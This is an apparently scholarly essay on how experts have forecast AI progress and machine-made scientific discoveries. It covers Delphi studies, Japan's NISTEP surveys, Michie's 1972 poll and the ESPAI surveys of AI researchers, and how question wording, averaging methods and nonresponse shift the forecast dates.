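The rounds did what they were supposed to do. On the typical repeated question, the final interquartile range was five-eighths as wide as the original one. Gordon and Helmer also found a simple pattern in the final answers. The width of the range was, on average, about equal to the distance of the median from the present, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median date is x years away, the middle half of the answers therefore runs from about

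(2/3)x to (5/3)x years away.

For an event expected in 20 years, that is 13 to 33 years. Respondents also gave the year by which they felt 90% confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% year. Someone who gave even odds of success within 20 years would need 36 years to reach 90% confidence. These ratios show how much doubt respondents attached to their median forecasts, but they don't show whether the respondents were well calibrated.

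The IQ item suggests that a narrower range isn't necessarily a better forecast. The middle half of its forecasts ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round and from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth. Language models that could read such questions and answer them sensibly appeared in the 2020s, a decade that the fourth-round range no longer included. One example can't show that the method generally does this, but it shows that experts can converge on a wrong answer.

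Some experimental evidence supports Delphi. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most convergence happens between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy, where it can be checked, increases with repetition. Dalkey and Brown (1971) tested the method on real predictions in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. They put 40 questions about the near future to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and obtained satisfactory answers for 32. Delphi worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions, whose answers are already known. Disagreement within a group was also a better guide to the group's accuracy on the predictions than on the almanac questions.

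That is encouraging for questions about next year, but it doesn't tell us much about scientific breakthroughs decades away, where respondents may all lack the same crucial information. Feedback helps when someone in the group knows something the others don't, but if nobody knows how to achieve the breakthrough, another round mainly shows respondents each other's guesses.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged faults in their study. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and some asked for a single date for a gradual change. People joined and left between rounds, so the answers may have converged partly because the panels' membership changed rather than because people changed their minds. Panels returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so each quarter of the answers came from three or four people. Members also answered questions outside their specialities.

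The most important objection for breakthroughs is that using the median works against the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that a dissenter can always give reasons and persuade the others, but admitted that they should have pressed harder for those reasons. Even then, only the panelists with unusual dates have to write a justification. Gordon and Helmer also conceded that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

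### Forecasts that depend on effort and publicity

The date of a discovery depends partly on how hard people try to make it, and only the weapons panel gave separate dates for different levels of effort. Its members gave one date assuming existing policy continued and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapon systems, they expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When they had to name a single date, which meant guessing whether a government would start such a programme, their answers became about 30% less precise. Any forecast of an AI discovery also involves guessing how much money will be spent on it.

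Publishing the forecast can itself change the effort. If investors read that a breakthrough is likely, they may pay for the research that produces it. One panellist thought this made forecasting circular, and Gordon and Helmer answered with a short argument. Let f(x) be the probability that the event will occur if the panel publishes a probability of x. The panel needs a value for which

f(x) = x.

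Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 20% chance of being developed if the panel publishes a forecast of zero, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by half a point. If the panel forecasts x, the chance is f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, so a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces. At least one matching forecast always exists if f has no sudden jumps. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, there may be several, and the panel's choice among them affects the technology's chances.

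### Japan's national surveys

Japan has used Delphi longer and on a larger scale than RAND did. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971. About 5,300 took part in the eleventh survey, in 2019, according to NISTEP (2024). For the twelfth, specialist committees drew up about 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). One field covers AI and computing, and another includes the mathematical sciences. Experts estimated when each topic would be realised, rated its importance and Japan's international position, and indicated what the country should do first. They answered in the summer of 2024, and the organisers planned to ask them the same questions again a few weeks later.

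NISTEP runs the surveys to inform government plans for science, so it has reasons to ask about a topic besides wanting to know when it will happen. The surveys have enough respondents to avoid RAND's problem of having only three or four people in each quarter of the answers, but adding respondents doesn't help when they all lack the same knowledge.

The institute has also tested whether a second round is worthwhile. In its tenth survey, it asked the questions only once because it wanted to see the full range of opinion before people converged. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba then examined how repeating the questions would affect the answers. Where the median forecast date changed, it tended to become two or three years later, and in about half of the topics the spread shrank to around five years. Answers changed most for distant events and for when society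 would adopt a technology. They recommend repeating the questions for uncertain topics such as emerging technologies. That makes sense if the second round adds information, but readers should be suspicious of a five-year spread on a topic nobody knows much about.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a simpler survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level, when AI would bring significant industrial benefits, and when AI would contribute to the study of the brain and vice versa. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs considered it negligible.

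AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that respondents split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years when asked about human-level intelligence. These answers were much more cautious than Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction of several great feats within ten years. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) used them to question the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong when she wrote.

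The 50-year answers pointed to 2022, which has also passed. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, and people still disagree about whether much stronger systems have reached adult human level. If machines had not reached it by the end of 2022, the most pessimistic third of the respondents were right. But their answer covered every year from 2023 onwards, so it is less impressive than correctly predicting a date.

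Michie did not ask when a machine would make a scientific discovery. His closest question, on brain studies, was about AI research helping another science, which could happen through new ideas rather than new machines. Yet his article describes DENDRAL, a program that was already doing part of a chemist's job. It proposed structures for an unknown molecule and used stored chemical knowledge to reject those that did not fit the measurements. For one compound, di-n-decyl ether, there were 11,428,365 possible structures. Data from a mass spectrometer reduced these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one. Michie wrote that the program outperformed postdoctoral chemists on some classes of molecule.

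Respondents who knew about DENDRAL could therefore have answered a question about machine discovery with "it has happened" or "not for 50 years", depending on whether they counted identifying a known type of molecule as a discovery. Michie himself wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, and that one could only record samples of opinion.

### Who answers, and why they answer as they do

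With 67 respondents, sampling error alone is considerable. If a third of a random sample that size chose an answer, the true share in the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 45%. This range assumes random selection, but Michie's article doesn't explain how the respondents were chosen. AI Impacts could not establish whether Michie had run the poll himself.

A later poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, was more open about its recruitment. It asked several groups when they expected high-level machine intelligence. One group was the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whom the organisers contacted in November 2012, more than a year after the event. About 15 of the 88 had attended a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of those who did not reply came from that workshop. Another group had attended conferences in Oxford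 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People who travel to such a conference probably find the idea more plausible than their colleagues do, so this group's answers are probably biased, even though the poll describes its groups carefully.

A small survey's strength is that respondents can explain their answers, much as they would in an interview. Their comments may be more useful than the median forecast, because other researchers can check a reason long before the forecast date arrives. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects remarks from respondents to the 2012 poll, includes one who declined to offer an opinion because they wanted AI to help people understand and improve their own intelligence. A survey that required everyone to name a year would have recorded a date for this person without that reason.

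Another respondent compared machine intelligence with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935. In between, Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The respondent did not think the theorem itself ruled out AI, but took it as an example of how researchers can find unexpected barriers as they understand a problem better. The argument supports wide uncertainty more than a late date, since researchers could also find an unexpected shortcut.

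## Mass surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks AI researchers about dozens of specific tasks, including several kinds of discovery. Michie's 1972 poll and the 2012 poll mainly asked when machines would match people in general, and neither had enough respondents to date many separate achievements. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions in the 2023 wave were identical to those in the two earlier waves, so readers can see how the profession's expectations changed.

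### How the survey works

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at the leading ones.

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
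| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest wave. The survey team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. In a pilot, they offered one group $50 and another nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about it. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the survey.

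AI Impacts published the results of the fourth wave in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that 2,052 people had replied, and that AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when published. In those months Google's system had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in the month the survey came out. Even the newest ESPAI answers therefore predate the results that have made it possible to check the old forecasts.

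The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. Respondents could not estimate dates for all of them in 15 minutes, so each received four at random, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Specialists in computer vision were therefore as likely as specialists in theorem proving to receive the questions about mathematics.

The survey asks when a task will be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would want to. A task can therefore be feasible up to a year before anyone does it, and one demonstrated in September 2026 may have been feasible already in late 2025.

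Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received the years and supplied the probabilities, and the other half did the reverse. The two groups gave noticeably different dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. People usually call this the median forecast, although it isn't quite the middle respondent's answer.

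### The discovery milestones

Seven of the questions concern discovery or research. Four of these have been in the survey since 2016. Three are about tasks, namely matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates), working out the laws of a virtual world, and proving publishable theorems. The fourth is about the job of AI researcher. The remaining three questions were new in 2023. Grace and colleagues show the dates for the AI researcher's job and the Putnam only on a chart. For the job, the table therefore gives just the change in the date. The Putnam is not on their list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

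| What machines must be able to do | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2023 | Change from 2022 to 2023 | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | 2.9 years earlier | Yes, in 2025; 25 years before the 2016 date and up to 8 before the 2023 date |
| Explore a virtual world, then "output the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form" | 2031 | 2035 | 3.5 years later | Depends on the reading |
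| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference, to the standard of an existing reproducibility contest, without further human input | Not asked | 2035 | New | No agreed date |
| Given a research question in one sentence, run a machine-learning study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, without further human input | Not asked | 2042 | New | No agreed date |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 2059 | 2045 | 0.1 years later | Arguably in part, in 2026; 19 years before the 2023 date |
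| Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | 2050 | New | Probably, in September 2026; 24 years early |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than people | – | – | 21.8 years earlier | No |

The Putnam row is the clearest. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student scored 90 on that exam.

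Whether AI has solved a long-open problem, as the survey worded it, depends on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. The solution counts if the company's staff gave the agents no mathematical help after setting the task, and if one accepts the version of the problem with an external force. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later doesn't meet the wording, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. This is odd, since the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem and its proof has passed a stricter check.

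Summaries of the survey tend to omit that the question about publishable theorems requires the machine to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs, and to do so routinely. OpenAI released hundreds of new results in October 2026, which looks routine enough. Whether a model chose the statements, and how many of them a top journal would accept, are separate questions. Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction had the same ambiguity, and whether this milestone counts as met still depends on how that ambiguity is resolved.

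The virtual-world question is hard to score for a different reason. In its example, an agent in a computer game with exactly Newtonian mechanics experiments with a ball and then writes down Newton's laws. When AI Impacts first asked this in 2016, a machine would have had to find the laws in the data. A language model trained on thousands of textbooks that state the laws could pass by recalling them, so only a world with unfamiliar laws would test whether it can find laws from data. Programs that fit equations to recordings of moving objects had also existed since 2009, so a generous reader could have called the task feasible before the survey began.

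### How surprising were the misses?

A gap of 24 years between forecast and event sounds enormous. It is easier to judge as a probability. Suppose a respondent thought a solution equally likely in each year until one arrived. A 50% chance within 27 years then implies about a 7% chance within the first three. The event did happen within three years, so a 7% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86. That is a bad miss, but a person who says 7% has not called the thing impossible. The same calculation gives the Putnam respondents of 2016 about a 17% chance of success within nine years. (The survey's own averaged curve need not have this simple shape, and it may well have given somewhat more weight to early dates.)

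Respondents also misjudged the order of the tasks, which is harder to excuse. In 2023 they put only six tasks more than ten years away, and five of those were research: the virtual world, the two machine-learning tasks and the two kinds of mathematics. The sixth was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which they gave a 50% chance of happening within 17 years. They put solving a long-open mathematical problem last of the 39 tasks, ten years after the wiring. By December 2026 AI had very probably solved such a problem, while electricians still wired houses. If respondents had only underestimated the general speed of progress, every task would have come early but in about the same order.

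Perhaps the respondents ranked tasks by how hard people find them. More people can learn to wire a house than to prove a deep theorem. But a machine can check a proof in software and immediately try again, which a robot pulling cable through a wall can't do. Kitano had made much the same point about slow and costly experiments.

Respondents also seem to have thought their own kind of work was unusually safe from automation. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), then one in the natural and social sciences (77). Healthcare practitioners got 56 answers and management 49. People know the difficult parts of their own jobs better than those of other jobs, so they may notice more obstacles to automating their own. They may also prefer to think they are hard to replace.

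### How the dates moved between waves

The best-known ESPAI question is about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Machines reach it when, without help, they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question is about when machines could take over every occupation. Respondents have always given much later dates for this, although the two events sound nearly the same. The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the dates for 2024 come from Portfolio.

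| Wave | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Accounts of these shifts can mislead, because the wait until a predicted date gets shorter every year even if nobody changes their mind. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the HLMI forecast had become about eight years shorter since 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The predicted date had moved by two years, from 2061 to 2059, and a later correction to the analysis reduced that shift to one year.

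The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the fourteen months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six venues instead of two, which might have changed the result by itself. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

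The specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 that were in both waves, 21 got an earlier date and 11 a later one, and the average change was one year. Many of the tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. The date for theorem proving was far enough away to move that much, but it hardly changed. Grace and colleagues compared the two waves after discarding the most extreme answers, and their confidence interval for theorem proving runs from 7.4 years later to 7.2 years earlier. A fall in proportion to the one for HLMI would have been at least eight years, just outside that interval. In the same comparison, the estimated date for the virtual world moved later, though the change could be chance.

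ChatGPT's first year led AI researchers to bring forward their forecasts of when machines would do everything, but not their forecasts for mathematics. This was reasonable given that the chatbots of 2023 wrote fluent prose but made elementary mistakes in proofs, but it turned out to be wrong. The forecast date for publishable theorems had moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2045 in the 2023 survey, and even the later survey's date was about two decades too late, judging by results three years after it.

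The only research question with a large shift was about the respondents' own job. The forecast date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. Respondents also skipped this question most often. About one in ten left the version that asked for years blank, compared with one in 25 for a typical question.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the average forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Researchers were converging on the middle of the century and had not become more open to a very early arrival.

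The ESPAI results don't fit well with the familiar complaint that experts always predict general AI in "about twenty years". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasters repeatedly placing general AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but warns that the evidence for this pattern comes from a limited set of predictions. If ESPAI respondents had a fixed distance in mind, the predicted year would have moved later by about a year every year. Instead, the distance fell from 45 years to 18 in a little over eight years. The forecasts from the last two waves do fall in the 15-to-25-year range, but those from earlier waves were much longer.

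### Did individual researchers change their minds?

Each ESPAI wave draws a fresh sample, so its forecast dates can change between waves because people change their minds or because different people answer. Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their late 2019 survey covered both a new sample of researchers and people who had answered in 2016.

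Respondents to the 2019 survey gave 2060 as the 50% year for human-level machine intelligence, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys, although the 2019 definition was slightly easier to meet because it allowed machines to fall short on a few tasks. Among people who answered both in 2016 and in 2019, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that anyone had become more pessimistic. Still, the results show no sign that individual researchers were bringing their general forecast forward before 2020, even though the 2019 survey found earlier dates for several of the nearer milestones.

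No comparable study followed the same people from 2022 to 2023, when the 13-year shift took place. Some of the researchers newly published in 2022 were younger and had entered the field when it was already booming. But Grace and colleagues found no significant link between forecast HLMI dates and time spent in the field, so newcomers alone are unlikely to account for the shift.

### Would technological progress then speed up?

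ESPAI also asked what would happen after HLMI arrived. This matters for forecasts of discovery because if machines take over research and then improve themselves, breakthroughs that seem decades apart might all come within a few years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first wave, in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023. Between 225 and 339 people answered the question each time. Respondents to another question estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything. The median for two years after HLMI was 10% in all three waves, while the median for thirty years after rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023.

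Respondents also judged the argument behind these scenarios. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback will make progress more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% called it about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median was on the border between "about even" and "unlikely". In 2022 and 2023 the median was in the "about even" band (a 41% to 60% chance).

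These answers stayed stable even though the forecast date of HLMI moved by more than a decade. ChatGPT evidently changed researchers' opinions about when machines would do everything, but not about what would follow. The large difference between the two-year and thirty-year answers suggests that they expected some delay between having the machines and feeling the effects, perhaps because experiments and factories take time, though the survey didn't ask for reasons.

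These answers are hard to use now, partly because the questions start from HLMI, when machines do every task better than people, while the argument requires only machines that do nearly all research. Research could speed up well before a robot can wire a house, and ESPAI has no question about that case. "Dramatically" is also vague. A mathematician who watched hundreds of new results appear on one day in October 2026 might say the increase had begun, while an economist looking at productivity growth would probably say it hadn't.

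The survey has one question about acceleration that doesn't require a forecast. It asked researchers whether their area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2016, 65% said the second half, 24% saw no difference, and 11% said the first. Most respondents in 2023 also chose the second half, but their median time in the area was only five years, so many were comparing periods of two or three years.

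### Region, seniority and field

The clearest difference between groups of respondents is regional. In the 2023 wave, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and nobody has established why. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count. They made these comparisons only for HLMI. Each discovery milestone received about 250 answers, split evenly between two versions of the question, so only large differences between regions would be detectable.

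The groups also responded at different rates. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invitee, people working in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least a thousand citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Grace and colleagues concluded that strong bias was unlikely, and wrote in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version of their paper that most groups responded at similar rates.

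A rough calculation supports them, at least for region. If half of the invited researchers belonged to the Asian group, the group's lower response rate would reduce its share of the answers to 42%. Because the group expected HLMI 11 years earlier, this would make the overall date too late by less than a year.

The shortage of people from industry is more worrying for forecasts of discovery. The two major mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and staff at such companies see new models months before other researchers do. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its fourth wave probably under-represents the leading AI companies too, since they publish less and less at the venues it samples from. The survey data can't show how much difference this makes, because they include no answers from the people the survey never reached.

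### What kind of evidence a mass survey is

A mass survey is a good way to find out what a profession thinks. ESPAI invites people by a rule and pays them the same whatever they answer, so it can't be hearing only from the most outspoken researchers. It didn't mainly attract enthusiasts either. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive.

That last figure is also a weakness. Most respondents had not thought much about the question and were answering several questions a minute. They had no reason to expect anyone to score their answers, and nobody had chosen them for the accuracy of their earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they take the wide spread of answers and the effects of wording as signs that the dates are not an accurate guide. They defend the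 survey by arguing that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That requires the errors to mostly cancel out, but in mathematics they didn't, and the average date was many years too late in both 2016 and 2023.

Forecasting when a Millennium Prize Problem will be solved requires knowing how quickly AI will improve and how far the problem is from being solved. AI researchers know something about the first but usually little about the second. It isn't clear that mathematicians would have done better, though. In October 2026, Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis, the same year AI researchers had given for a long-open problem three years earlier, even though he had seen far more of what the machines could do.

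## How wording, sampling and statistics change the answer

AI Impacts' date of 2050 for AI solving a long-open mathematical problem depends partly on how it worded the question and combined the answers, and other reasonable choices would have given other dates. The ESPAI is unusually useful for measuring the effect of wording because it assigns different wordings to respondents at random. If two large groups then give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly responsible.

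### Giving a year or giving a probability

In the fixed-years form of the ESPAI's date questions, respondents supply the probabilities; in the fixed-probabilities form, they supply the years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. These are the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

| Fixed years: how likely is HLMI within... | Median answer | Fixed probabilities: how long until HLMI is... | Median answer |
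|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years? | 10% | 10% likely? | 5 years |
| 20 years? | 30% | 50% likely? | 20 years |
| 40 years? | 50% | 90% likely? | 50 years |

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability typically gave HLMI even odds within 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability within a given number of years typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put even odds at 17 years for the first form and 34 for the second. Their headline date of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight. Using only one form would have produced a date of 2040 or 2057.

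Nobody knows why this happens, though it has happened in every wave that Grace and colleagues describe. One possible but untested explanation is that "in which year will this be 90% likely?" presupposes that the event will happen, whereas the other form lets a sceptic simply give low probabilities.

 Some respondents refused the presupposition and wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years.

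Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. The fixed-probabilities form produces earlier dates, so it would probably seem more accurate for the mathematical milestones that AI has since reached earlier than forecast. But earlier dates will seem more accurate whenever events come early, and the same form would have made the over-optimistic forecasts of the 1960s worse.

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million when respondents gave odds of "1 in X" on a form that listed some rare events for comparison, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less suggestible because they work with numbers, but don't rule out a smaller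 effect.

### All tasks or all occupations

In the 2023 wave of the ESPAI, the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations were 69 years apart. In the other waves, the gap was between 56 and 104 years. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, a consistent person could give occupations an earlier date but never a later one. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest several explanations:

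- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. People who have just thought of a very hard case may give a later date for all cases.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
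- Some respondents may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

The first explanation can't account for much of the gap between 2047 and 2116 on its own, because respondents would need to think that a disruption lasting decades was roughly as likely as not. The last is easy to believe, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Someone hurrying through a survey could misread the question just as the specialists who wrote that review did. AI Impacts could test most of these explanations by varying one feature at a time, but according to Portfolio, the researchers still called the cause unclear after the 2024 wave.

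This affects forecasts of discovery too. The survey lists the AI researcher's job among occupations and writing a machine-learning paper among tasks, so any difference between their forecast dates may come partly from the question format.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three points to estimate the probabilities for the years between them. It chooses the curve that minimises the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, then averages the heights of everyone's curves in each year.

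The averaging can make a large difference. Here are three invented respondents:

| Chance of the milestone within | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean of the three** | 20% | 37% | 43% | 50% |
| **Middle answer** | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, reach even odds after 10, 20 and 100 years. The median of these dates is 20 years, but the mean of their probabilities doesn't reach 50% until year 40. C's low probabilities hold the mean down, while the median date would be the same if C's date were 30 years away or 3,000. The mean can also be less cautious than the median. At year 10, the mean probability is twice the median probability because A is so optimistic.

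Averaging the dates themselves would not be useful. If C had written "never", which is recorded as 100 million years, the average would be about 33 million years. In the real data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three points exactly. One respondent gave 90% for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski blames the use of squared differences, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change in belief than from 50% to 55%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he used curves that pass exactly through all three points, the overall result barely changed.

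### How far the re-analysis moved the headline

Adamczewski did this work for AI Impacts, which plans to use his code in later waves. He also replaced the mean with the median and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
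| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure for occupations under the original method is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.) The same survey can therefore give a headline date of 2047 or 2073, and the 20% date moves by 17 years.

Adamczewski argues for pooling because readers will remember only one date whatever researchers do, and they have been choosing the earlier one. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The sample is tiny but very lopsided. But if respondents took the two questions to be about different events, the pooled date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement.

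He has very low confidence in the switch to the median, which he made mostly for convenience. Another candidate was the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies n people's odds together and takes the nth root. It gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%, while the same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did, because a single 0% makes the whole group's forecast 0%.

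He is most confident about showing how much respondents disagree, which doesn't change the headline result. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The shaded band on the earlier charts showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so almost no one gave an answer close to the average.

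Using the median instead of the mean would probably not have improved the forecasts about mathematics. Adamczewski compared the two for HLMI, for all occupations and for four individual jobs, and in all six cases the median gave lower probabilities for the early years. If the mathematical questions follow the same pattern, the median would have given an even lower probability of a solution by 2026.

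### Who didn't answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, no averaging method will correct the resulting bias.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of people who answered any question in the survey reached the final page, so few can have quit over a question they disliked. Around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer.

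People who never opened the survey could also have biased the results. The invitation was vague, but it named the organisers and linked to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could guess the contents. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of those who stayed away did so because of their opinions, a figure that Grace considers unlikely. She also checked whether people worried about AI had distorted the results on extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence against that distortion, but it doesn't show whether enthusiasts for AI mathematics were more likely to respond.

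The comparison of respondents with non-respondents has a similar limit. It covered only what the researchers could look up or guess from public data, not what the non-respondents believed. Two people with identical careers may disagree about machine-made proofs, and the more enthusiastic one may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the subject.

If half of the respondents hold some opinion, they make up 7.5% of everyone contacted. Without any assumption about the 85% who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Nobody thinks the bias is that bad, but the survey's claim to represent the field depends on the people who didn't reply being fairly similar to those who did, and the demographic checks support this only indirectly.

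### A share of votes reported as a probability

The best-documented error in reporting these surveys concerns LEAP. In an early wave, panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these estimated shares of panelists as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

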